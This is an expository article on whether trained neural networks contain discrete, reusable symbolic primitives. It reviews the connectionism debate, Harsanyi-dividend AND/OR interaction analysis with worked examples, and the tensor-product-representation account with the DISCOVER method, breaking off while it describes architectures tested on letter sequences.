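# Symbolic concepts in neural networks: whether learned inference patterns are discrete, reusable primitives

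## What it would mean for a network to contain a symbolic primitive

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as the next word or a label, through long chains of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the numbers in these chains until the outputs are right, and no programmer writes the intermediate steps. Nothing inside looks like a word, a rule or a logical formula. Several research groups nevertheless report that they can describe what trained networks have learned with a small set of discrete patterns that recur and combine much as symbols do. Other researchers think that a network's knowledge is graded and spread out, and that a list of discrete patterns is at best a rough summary of it.

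A symbolic primitive would be a discrete piece of a network's inference that recurs across cases and combines with other such pieces. Whether networks contain them is disputed. Being symbolic is different from being easy for people to interpret. A quantity inside a network that rises smoothly with how cheerful a film review sounds would be easy to interpret, but it would not be a symbol. A symbol could also stand for something that no human language has a word for.

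### The parts of a network

The basic description of a neural network has changed little since Smolensky set it out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Connectionism is the older name for modelling thought with neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activation value. A unit computes this number from the values of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the strength, or weight, of its connection. The weights hold what the network has learned and do the job of the program in an ordinary computer.

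Modern networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, from the values of earlier layers. Language models first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer then produces one activation vector per token. Most current language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between tokens. An attention head computes how relevant other tokens are to a given token, then adds a mix of information from them, weighted by relevance, to that token's vector.

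The network ends by scoring the possible outputs. A common score is the log odds, which is ln(p/(1 − p)) for an output the network gives probability p. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have log odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6. This scale is convenient because separate contributions can add up on it, while probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1.

A causal intervention is a change a researcher makes to the network's internal state, such as erasing part of an activation vector, to test whether the network's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts.

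### One sentence in three codings

A local coding could represent "cats chase dogs" by switching on one unit and "dogs chase cats" by switching on another. This distinguishes the two sentences, but their codes share no parts.

A distributed coding spreads each item over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Suppose "cats" is the vector (1, 3), "chase" is (2, 0) and "dogs" is (4, 1), and the network codes a sentence by adding its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are then both coded as (7, 4), because addition ignores order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use this pair of sentences to introduce what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the problem of how a network can tie each item to its position.

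A symbolic coding is an expression whose parts occupy positions. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is the subject, "chase" is the verb and "dogs" is the object. "Dogs chase cats" has the same three parts, but with the subject and object swapped. Any process that can find the subject of one sentence can find the subject of the other.

A vector spread over thousands of units can still have symbolic structure if the same operation binds each word vector to a position vector before the results are summed, as in Smolensky's tensor product representation. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that spreading a code over many units does not by itself give it constituents. A representation has constituents only if its parts are themselves representations, and the single units in a distributed code usually represent nothing on their own.

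### Five tests

Claims about primitives differ in how much they demand. Five properties cover most of what researchers have asked for:

- Sparsity: for a given input, a few primitives account for most of what the network does. The need for thousands of them would count against the claim.
- Discreteness: each primitive is either present or absent. Intermediate values that shift the behaviour smoothly would count against it.
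- Recurrence: the same primitives turn up for many inputs, and in networks that started from different random weights or trained on different data. A fresh list for every input would be a bad sign.
- Systematic combination: a primitive makes the same kind of contribution alongside new partners, including partners that it never had in training.
- Causal dependence: an intervention on the primitive changes the network's behaviour in the way the primitive's supposed content predicts, and leaves the rest alone.

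Few authors require all five. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) calls any small part of a network "near-symbolic" if it is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construction, and admits that the notion is hard to define precisely. That standard requires something like sparsity, along with causal dependence, but does not require that the parts ever combine with each other.

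In principle, a system can have some of these properties without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a phrase book. Each sentence needs only one entry, the entry is either in the book or not, and the reader's reply depends on it, so the book can count as sparse, discrete and causally effective. But the reader can't reuse or recombine parts of the entries, and so could know the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Conversely, a network that predicts people's comfort from temperature and humidity could need only those two quantities. Both would matter for every input and affect the output, but neither would be discrete.

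Trained networks are a less obvious case. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) built a set of synthetic images in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. They gave the images to five image models and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the layout, shape or edge style from the models' output vectors. Even when a probe had seen each property in only one combination, it read that property correctly about three quarters of the time in unfamiliar combinations, well above chance. So the models' representations of the properties recurred across contexts. The researchers then removed from each vector the direction that best separated the values of one property, such as layout. After layout was removed, the probes mostly failed to read it but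 could still read the shape and edge style, which suggests that the representations have separable parts.

The last step tested whether erasing a property made the models worse at naming the images. If "dax" and "slup" differ only in layout, a system that names images by their parts should confuse the two once the layout is gone. But in all five models, accuracy on the erased property stayed far above chance, so the classifier that named the images must have used something other than what the probes had detected. One possibility Lovering and Pavlick raise is that the vectors code "oval and horizontal" as a separate unit, alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and that naming uses only the compound.

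It is doubtful how much this shows about the models, since the erasure method may be at fault. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, the published figures come from a single round of erasure, and further rounds damaged all the properties together. But the case still shows that a property can pass tests for being readable, reusable and separable in a vector without any evidence that the behaviour depends on it in that form.

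Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to whether a system combines concepts. The usual experiment trains a system on red circles and blue squares, then tests it on a blue circle. Pavlick argues in *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* that success on this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for compositional concepts. A system without them may pass because the training data, which researchers often cannot inspect, included blue circles, or because it interpolates between familiar items in a continuous space instead of combining their parts. A system with symbols may still fail because it mistakes the blue circle for a red one, or because its expectations from training outweigh the evidence.

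The same problem applies to discreteness. Boleda points to the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Its output varies smoothly for inputs near zero but is almost binary for inputs far from zero, so a continuous mechanism can behave like a switch. A strict rule can also produce graded results. Pavlick describes a learner that applies an exact rule of agreement ("singular noun, singular verb") but is unsure which words are singular, especially rare ones. Its errors would depend on word frequency, just as they would if it had no rule at all.

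### The dispute of the 1980s and 1990s

These difficulties come from an older debate about the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called Classical models, in which complex mental representations contain simpler ones as parts and take their meaning from those parts and their arrangement, and mental processes are sensitive to that structure. They illustrate this with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine has a rule that applies to any expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down P, however long P may be. In the contrasting network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the first node's label contains an "A", and the network would run in exactly the same way with other labels or none. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the structure has to cause the behaviour, so a system that stored symbolic expressions but worked by some other means would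 not qualify.

Their main argument was from systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", which is expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts but unexplained if each is an unstructured whole. They also considered a possible way around this, in which a network represents the thought that John loves Mary by a set of primitive features such as "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". This fails for the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, because the same set of features also fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many primitives as a language has sentences. McCoy and colleagues still use a milder form of the argument. They doubt that language models keep an independent code for every pairing of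 a word with a position, since the number of codes would have to be very large.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) disputed that structure was the real point of difference, replying in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations into networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that a network can implement a Classical machine but, as Lovering and Pavlick observe, did not say how to tell whether a given network does so.

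Smolensky held a moderate version of the opposite view. He thought that the concepts people consciously use correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. In a model of the English past tense, for example, the word "go" is a large pattern over features as fine as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". In his view, exact laws hold only among the units, so laws stated in terms of whole concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

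Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew the contrast more sharply in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Everyday psychology, they argue, treats beliefs as functionally discrete, so a person can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. It also assumes that one belief can produce an action or an inference while another, equally relevant, plays no part. To show a system without this property, they trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", true or false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It learned all 16 propositions and also correctly judged two it had not been trained on, that cats have legs and that cats have scales. No part of the network stood for any single proposition. When they trained a second network on the same propositions plus one, its weights differed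 from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added belief.

They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they did not argue that human memory does work this way. Their demonstration also relies heavily on inspecting the weights, which can fail to reveal structure that is present. McCoy and colleagues show how a linear transformation can stretch and rotate a vector code with perfectly regular parts into an unreadable list of numbers, although another layer of the network could easily undo the transformation.

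The eliminative position, at one end of the debate, is that symbolic descriptions have no part in explaining what a network does, because an account of its units and weights replaces them. The implementational position, at the other end, is that the network carries out a symbolic procedure, so the symbolic description is exact and complete at its own level. Smolensky rejected both and held that symbolic accounts can be approximately right within limits.

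### Three places to look

A primitive might be sought in three different parts of the story, and the evidence needed is different in each.

In one sense, a symbolic primitive is a pattern in the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. A researcher can look for one by hiding some of the words in a sentence and measuring how the log odds of an output change. If "not" and "good" together raise the log odds that a review is classified as "negative", and the effect disappears when either word is hidden, the pair is a candidate primitive. The Harsanyi dividend, a formula from game theory, measures the size of such joint effects. The method doesn't examine the network's internals, so two networks that give the same scores for every input, masked or whole, will have the same primitives in this sense, even if they work differently inside. It would count against the claim that a network contains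 such primitives if explaining its outputs required very many patterns, or patterns that change from each input to the next.

Symbolic primitives might also be found in the activation vectors. Here the primitives are the elements of a structure and the positions they occupy, and the claim is that a vector encodes them in a form that other parts of the network can separate. The claim would be weaker if "cats" as subject and "cats" as object had unrelated codes, or if the structure could be read from the vector but intervening on it had no effect.

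The last place a symbolic primitive could be is in the components that do the computing. Boleda gives the example of a transformer that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers have traced this prediction to a circuit in which attention heads perform operations such as copying. The vectors involved are continuous, but an operation like "copy the name from there to here" would be a primitive if the same heads performed it for any name, not just common ones, and if removing them affected the prediction.

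Of Fodor and Pylyshyn's two commitments, combinatorial structure concerns the vectors, and sensitivity to structure concerns the components that operate on them. Their Classical machine needs both. A short list of input patterns doesn't show that a network has either, because the network could produce those patterns without any internal part that corresponds to them.

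## The interaction view: outputs as sums of AND and OR patterns

The idea that primitives are patterns in how a network's outputs depend on its inputs comes mainly from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has published more than 20 papers on it. The group describes a primitive inference pattern as a set of input variables, such as words or image patches, that act together on the output, and calls such a set an interaction.

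*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. A network might learn a joint effect of "green" and "hand" that pushes its output towards "beginner". The effect appears only when both words are present, so the pattern works like a logical AND.

The group doesn't claim to have settled what a concept is. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) set aside questions about human cognition and ask only whether a fairly small set of patterns can explain how a network's score changes from one input to another. They want the patterns to be sparse, to recur across inputs of the same category, and to have effects that add up to the network's score however a researcher masks the input. In *Mathematical Principles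 and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) add that interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons. They also accept that there are ways to describe what a network computes other than AND and OR patterns, and that their description is not fully equivalent to the network's true function.

### How to measure an interaction

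The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the input variables, usually about ten.
2. Choose a baseline for each variable, which is a neutral value that stands for its absence.
3. Run the network on every masked sample, meaning every combination of visible and hidden variables, and record the score each time. Ten variables give 2^10 = 1,024 masked samples. The score is usually the log odds of the correct label or, for a language model, of the next token it predicts.
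4. Compute an effect for every set of variables from these scores.

The variables depend on the type of input. For language models, Zhang and colleagues pick ten meaningful words or phrases from the prompt by hand. To mask a phrase, they replace its embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input) with a baseline embedding. For image classifiers, they divide the activations of an early layer into a 5 × 5 grid and use the ten blocks with the largest average activation. For motorbikes represented as clouds of 3D points, they use nine labelled parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, and mask a part by moving its points to the centre of the cloud.

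The last step uses the Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi introduced into game theory in 1963. Write v(T) for the score when only the variables in T are visible (the group's papers write v(x_T)). The effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S.

The subsets include S itself and the empty set ∅, and |S| is the number of variables in S. A score gets a plus sign if T leaves out an even number of the variables in S, and a minus sign if the number is odd. The effect is v(a) − v(∅) for a single variable a, and v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅) for a pair. The effect of any set is the score with its members visible, minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside it.

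Suppose a model gives the meaning "beginner" log odds of 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. These correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 55%, 52% and 82%. The effect of "green" is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, the effect of "hand" is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and the effect of the pair is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. So four fifths of the total rise in log odds depends on the two words occurring together.

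Adding up the effects whose words are all visible gives back each of the four scores:

| Visible words | Recorded score | Sum of effects |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "hand" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both | 1.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.5 |

### The universal matching theorem

This agreement holds for any number of variables. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, proved that for every set T of visible variables,

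v(T) = Σ I(S), summed over every subset S of T.

With ten variables, for example, 1,024 effects exactly reproduce 1,024 scores, a property the group calls universal matching. The effect of the empty set is v(∅), the score with everything masked.

The proof relies on cancellation. In the example, v(green) appears twice in the final sum, with a plus sign in the effect of "green" and a minus sign in the effect of the pair, so it drops out. The general argument is similar, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives it in full. If L lies inside T and has k fewer members, v(L) appears once for each set that contains L and lies inside T, with a sign that alternates as members are added. There are "k choose m" such sets with m extra members, so the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k. This is zero unless k is zero, so only v(T) remains.

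Ren and colleagues also proved that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of AND effects with this property. It is unique because the effects can be solved for one set at a time, starting with the smallest. The fully masked score determines the effect of the empty set, the scores with one visible variable then determine the single-variable effects, and each larger set adds one new score, which determines its one unknown effect.

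The proof does not require v to be a trained network and also holds for a network with random weights or a table of 1,024 random numbers. Exact matching is therefore not evidence that a network contains primitives, and Li and Zhang themselves warn that the effects could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output.

The group also uses the name "universal matching" for a stronger statement, that a short list of large effects closely approximates every masked score. This statement could be false, since a table of random numbers would generally need nearly all of its effects. The group reports that 50 to 150 effects are typically enough for a language model's prompt. The case for interactions as primitives depends on the stronger statement and on whether the same interactions recur elsewhere.

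### Why AND patterns are not enough

Some very simple behaviour cannot be described by a short list of AND patterns. Suppose an image classifier recognises a cat by its ears, and two patches each show one ear. The score is 1 if either or both patches are visible and 0 if both are masked. Each patch has an AND effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative term corrects for double counting, but read literally, it would mean that seeing both ears is evidence against a cat.

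A single OR pattern describes the same behaviour, with an effect of 1 whenever at least one of the patches is visible. Describing k interchangeable patches with AND patterns alone takes 2^k − 1 terms with alternating signs, so one OR term replaces seven AND terms for three patches and 1,023 for ten.

Language has the same kind of redundancy. Li and Zhang (2023) give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing" in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, where either adjective makes the review negative. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), from the same group, studied a network that estimates white's chance of winning the board game Go from the stones on the board. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, they added OR patterns because they expected Go to involve more complex logic than most tasks.

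They derived the OR formula from the AND formula by swapping presence and absence. "At least one stone is present" means the same as "not all of the stones are absent", so an OR pattern is an AND pattern over absences with its sign reversed. Its effect is

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S,

for any non-empty S, where N∖T means all the variables except those in T. For the two patches, this gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1 for the pair and 1 − 1 = 0 for each patch alone.

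OR effects alone can also match any set of scores exactly. For "green hand", the formula gives 1.4 for "green", 1.3 for "hand" and −1.2 for the pair. When only "green" is visible, the effects for "green" and the pair apply and add up to 0.2, which is the correct score. But this describes an idiom awkwardly, because the effects are large and mostly cancel. AND patterns suit evidence that works only in combination, while OR patterns suit redundant evidence.

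Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, found both AND and OR patterns in language models. In one prompt, an AND pattern of "strong" and "spatial" added 0.87 to the log odds that the next token would be "variation", multiplying the odds by about 2.4. In another, an OR pattern of "fly" and "airspace" subtracted 0.53 from the log odds of "rules", so the presence of either word cut the odds by about 40%.

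### Fitting AND and OR patterns together

The group's current model uses both types. For any masked sample, it adds a constant for the fully masked score, the effect of each AND pattern whose variables are all visible, and the effect of each OR pattern with at least one visible variable.

To find these effects, the researchers split every score v(T) into a part for AND patterns to explain and a part for OR patterns to explain:

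v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + γ_T and v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − γ_T.

The AND formula applies to the first part and the OR formula to the second. Each masked sample has its own adjustable number γ_T, so an input with ten variables has 1,024 of them. The two parts always add up to v(T), and each formula matches its part exactly, so every choice of the γ values fits the scores perfectly and choosing between them requires another criterion.

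The group chooses the split with the smallest total of absolute effects. This resembles the LASSO, a statistical method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and so tends to set many of them to exactly zero. In the two-patch case, using only AND patterns gives a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Dividing every score equally between the two types gives 2. A single OR pattern gives 1, so the group chooses the OR pattern.

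The answer isn't always unique, though. The original description of "green hand" has effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2, which total 1.5. Another description gives "green" 0.1, "green AND hand" 1.3 and "green OR hand" 0.1. It matches all four scores with the same number of terms and the same total. The word "hand" has its own effect only in the original description, and neither the scores nor the fitting criterion favours one description over the other.

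Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, found that this ambiguity matters in practice. They ran the fit twice on the same BERT language model and the same film-review text, changing only the starting values of γ, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type from each run. The two lists overlapped by only 21%. To address this, they fit the interactions jointly for several networks trained for the same task. For each set of variables, the main penalty applies only to the largest effect among the networks, so a pattern that all of them share adds little more to the penalty than a pattern found in one. The resulting lists agree much better across networks, though partly because the new penalty is lower when the networks agree.

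### Small noise in the scores

Noise is another problem, because computing an interaction effect among k variables means adding and subtracting 2^k scores. Chen and colleagues showed that if each score carries independent random noise with variance σ², the effect has noise with variance 2^k · σ². The standard deviation therefore doubles for a pair of variables and grows 32-fold for ten, so fluctuations of about 0.01 in the scores become about 0.32 in the effect. That is larger than some effects the group reports as meaningful, such as the 0.19 that Lou and colleagues found for "virtually" and "virginia".

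The group handles this by letting the fit depart slightly from the recorded scores. In one version, they let each score shift by a small amount and choose the shifts and the γ values together to minimize the sum of absolute effects. Li and Zhang's technical note suggests limiting the shift to 5% of the gap between the score for the whole input and the score with everything masked. The more recent formulation by Zhang and colleagues requires the model to match every masked score to within a tolerance ε, set to 2% of that gap averaged over inputs.

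The tolerance removes small effects that may come only from noise, but it can also remove small effects that are real. Because the researchers required the full model to match the network within this tolerance, a graph in which the two sets of scores coincide shows only that the fitting worked. The informative result is the small number of patterns the fit needed.

### Deciding what goes on the list

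The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues contrast a second-order pattern of "force" and "mass" with a fifth-order pattern of "laws", "between", "force", "mass" and "and". They regard low-order patterns as generally more reliable.

Almost no effect is exactly zero in practice, so the researchers also need a threshold to decide which interactions are salient and therefore count as primitives. Li and Zhang, like Chen and colleagues, keep interactions whose absolute effect exceeds 5% of the largest one. Zhou and colleagues used 15% for Go. In the "green hand" example, the largest effect is 1.2, so the 5% threshold is 0.06 and all three effects pass. The 15% threshold is 0.18, which excludes "hand". The number of primitives therefore depends partly on convention, and counts from papers with different thresholds are not directly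 comparable.

The list also depends on which variables the researchers chose, since the rest of the input stays visible. If "green" were part of this fixed background, adding "hand" would raise the score from 0.2 to 1.5, and the method would report a first-order effect of 1.3 for "hand" and no pair. In the Go study, the variables were five white and five black stones, and any other stones on the board stayed in place. An interaction among these ten is therefore an effect measured in that position, and it may depend on stones that are not in the formula.

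The interaction effects can also change with the choice of baseline, and Ren and colleagues describe the best choice as an open problem. They started from each variable's average value and let the method adjust it slightly to shorten the list of strong interactions. The matching stays exact after any such change because the theorem holds for whatever scores the baseline produces.

The patterns are binary partly because of the method, too. Each variable is either masked or unmasked, so a pattern can only be on or off, though its effect is a real number.

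### The relation to Shapley values

A more familiar way to explain a network's output is to give each input variable a share of the credit. The Shapley value, also from game theory, averages how much a variable adds to the score over all the orders in which the variables could appear. Ren and colleagues use an older result of Harsanyi's to connect Shapley values to interactions. Each interaction's effect I(S) is divided equally among the variables in S, and a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares, I(S)/|S|, over all the sets S that contain it.

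In the example, the Shapley value of "green" is its own 0.2 plus half of the pair's 1.2, or 0.8. For "hand" it is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The two values add up to 1.5, the full rise in the score. But a different network in which "green" always adds 0.8 and "hand" always adds 0.7, with no joint effect, would have the same Shapley values. Only the interactions distinguish the idiom from two independent clues, because they correctly give the score for "green" alone as 0.2 in the first network and 0.8 in the second.

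Game theorists have also defined measures for groups of variables, including the Shapley interaction index, which is another weighted sum of Harsanyi dividends. Ren and colleagues compared their method with these measures on functions with known patterns. One function was x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6, where each variable is 0 or 1, so each product is an AND pattern. They scored each method by dividing the number of patterns in both the true and extracted lists by the number in either list. On functions of this type, the Harsanyi dividend scored 1.00 and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.61.

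The perfect score follows from the algebra, since the formula recovers such products exactly. A more informative test used two neural networks trained to imitate functions built from known AND and OR patterns. The method scored 0.97 and 0.98 on these, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. So if a network has learned a function of this form, the method can recover the patterns well. Nobody can check this directly for networks trained on ordinary language or images, because there is no known list of true patterns to compare against.

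### The cost of 2^n evaluations

Each added variable doubles the number of masked samples. Ten variables need 1,024 runs of the network, 13 need 8,192 and 25 need about 33.5 million. In one experiment on image classifiers, Zhang, Ren and Lou wanted to score every masked version of the full 5 × 5 grid, but they judged 25 variables intractable and merged neighbouring blocks to get 13.

For language models, the fine-tuning study reports that calculating all the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds. It argues that fewer than ten important pieces of text are often enough to capture how a model reaches its prediction, and that a whole phrase or sentence can serve as a single variable. These choices keep the calculation practical, but they hide any interactions inside a phrase and treat text not chosen as a variable as fixed background.

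Other researchers have tried to avoid running every masked sample. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) treats the task as computing a Möbius transform, the operation that turns masked scores into AND effects. If only K interactions matter and none involves more than t variables, the number of runs grows roughly as K · t · log n instead of 2^n. The Möbius transform can amplify small errors in the scores, so *SPEX* (2025) first fits a Fourier transform, where small errors stay small, and then converts the result into AND effects. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a later variant, ProxySPEX, that keeps only the smallest set of Fourier terms accounting for at least 95% of their total squared size.

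These shortcuts can handle far more than ten variables, but they save computation by assuming that a few terms dominate. If a network's output depended on very many interactions, they would either miss much of its behaviour or lose most of their speed advantage.

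## The role-filler view: symbol structures inside activation vectors

The role-filler view describes the activation vectors inside a network, whereas interactions describe its outputs. Its primitives are fillers, the elements of a structure (such as the word "cats"), and roles, the positions those elements occupy (such as subject). McCoy and colleagues propose that ordinary networks learn to encode structured inputs as tensor product representations (TPRs), in which one fixed operation binds each filler vector to its role vector.

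Smolensky developed TPRs as a way to build symbol structures into networks. In 1990 he also raised the possibility that networks might learn to produce TPRs on their own, but the networks of that time were too weak at language for anyone to check. The 2026 hypothesis is that today's networks learn TPRs without being designed to. Unrelated codes for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object would be evidence against this, as would vectors that recorded which words were present but not where.

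### The binding problem

Adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same sum. It would also fail to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P", and concatenate(x, y) from concatenate(y, x). A network that handles such inputs correctly must somehow solve this binding problem, which cognitive scientists have mostly studied in the brain.

A tensor product representation (TPR) needs only one vector per word and one per position, and computes the combinations from them. For 50,000 words in 1,000 positions, that is 51,000 vectors. A network that instead learned a separate vector for every combination would need 50 million, though for 80 nouns in two positions it would need only 160, which it could easily store. The separately learned vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" could also be completely unrelated, so a part of the network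 that had learned to recognise one would be no better at recognising the other.

### The formula and a worked example

A TPR codes a structure as

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b, summed over every filler and its role.

Here f_i is the vector for a filler, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the products in a matrix. W and b, which are the same for every input, turn the sum of these matrices into a vector of the size the network uses.

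In this example, "cats" is the vector (1, 3), "dogs" is (4, 1), the subject role is (2, 1), and the object role is (1, 1). The tensor product of "cats" and the subject role is a matrix with rows (1 × 2, 1 × 1) and (3 × 2, 3 × 1), which are (2, 1) and (6, 3). The example omits the verb because it contributes the same matrix to both sentences.

| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
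| Subject matrix (by rows) | "cats": (2, 1), (6, 3) | "dogs": (8, 4), (2, 1) |
| Object matrix (by rows) | "dogs": (4, 4), (1, 1) | "cats": (1, 1), (3, 3) |
| Sum of the two matrices | (6, 5), (7, 4) | (9, 5), (5, 4) |
| Plain sum of the nouns, without roles | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |

The two sentences have the same plain sum but different matrices. An operation called unbinding recovers the words from a matrix. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe it as multiplying the matrix by an unbinding vector, chosen so that its dot product is 1 with the role of interest and 0 with every other role. For the subject role this vector is (1, −1), because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Multiplying the first sentence's matrix by it gives (6 − 5, 7 − 4) = (1, 3), which is "cats". Multiplying the second sentence's matrix by it gives (9 −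 5, 5 − 4) = (4, 1), which is "dogs". The unbinding vector for objects is (−1, 2), and it gives "dogs" from the first matrix and "cats" from the second.

Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding the verb to the example would require role vectors with at least three numbers. Networks can represent more roles than this if small errors are acceptable. But if two roles have the same vector, unbinding can't separate them. If subject and object both had the vector (1, 1), both sentences would have the same matrix, with rows (5, 5) and (4, 4), which is the binding problem again.

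Smolensky's original TPRs did not include W and b. McCoy and colleagues add them for two reasons. First, a network's vector might have 127 numbers, and because 127 is prime, no matrix with at least two rows and two columns has that many entries. Second, stretching or rotating a code leaves its structure intact, much as converting heights from feet to metres does not change the heights.

The map W often compresses the matrix heavily, which makes unbinding harder in practice. In one experiment, Zhang and McCoy fitted matrices of 4,096 entries to vectors of 256 numbers. An approximate inverse of W still recovered the matrix well enough for unbinding, but they have no principled explanation for this.

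Even with W and b, a TPR is a restrictive hypothesis. If roles count positions from the left, then replacing Q with V at the start of a list must change the vector by the same amount whatever letters follow. So the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. Most functions from lists to vectors would break this rule. Zhang and McCoy checked a similar rule in small networks trained to copy or reverse lists of numbers. When they combined the vectors of three lists in this way, the closest match among the vectors of all the lists in the test was the correct list 99.2% of the time.

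### DISCOVER: fit, replace and score

To test the hypothesis on a trained network, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". Their running example is a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, sees only this vector and writes the output from it. The method has four steps:

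1. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each filler. Here the fillers are the letters.
2. Fit a TPR to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to make the squared difference between the TPR's vectors and the real ones as small as possible.
3. Give the fitted vectors to the decoder in place of the real ones, with no further training of either part.
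4. Score the result on lists that played no part in the fitting. An answer counts as correct only if the whole output sequence is right.

The replacement removes the whole encoder and uses a formula with known parts instead. If the decoder still gives the right answers, the formula can do the job of an encoder that nobody could previously interpret.

Choosing the roles is harder than choosing the fillers, because a network could keep track of positions in many ways. The researchers compared five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

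| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Wickelroles (neighbouring letters) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

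The bag-of-words scheme, which serves as the control, uses the same fillers and fitting procedure as the other schemes but gives every letter the same role. The fitted vector can therefore represent which letters occur and how often, but not their order. If this scheme did as well as the rest, a good score would show only that the vector encodes the letters and their counts.

The researchers trained ten copies of the reversing network from different random starting weights. The bidirectional scheme scored at least 99.98% on every copy, and right-to-left roles did nearly as well. Left-to-right roles did badly, and the bag-of-words scheme did very poorly. The difference between the two directions makes sense for reversal, because the decoder has to begin with the last letter. The lists had one to six letters, so the third letter from the left was sometimes the last one and sometimes not.

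### Letter sequences in four kinds of network

To find out whether this was a quirk of one network, McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four architectures and three tasks. The tasks were copying, reversing and interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The architectures were:

- multi-layer perceptrons, which take in the whole list at once
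- gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one letter at a time, as in the running example
- transformers
- a "bottleneck" transformer that the researchers designed for the purpose.

An ordinary transformer produces one vector per letter, so each vector may need to hold only a single letter and its position. In the bottleneck version, the decoder can access only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

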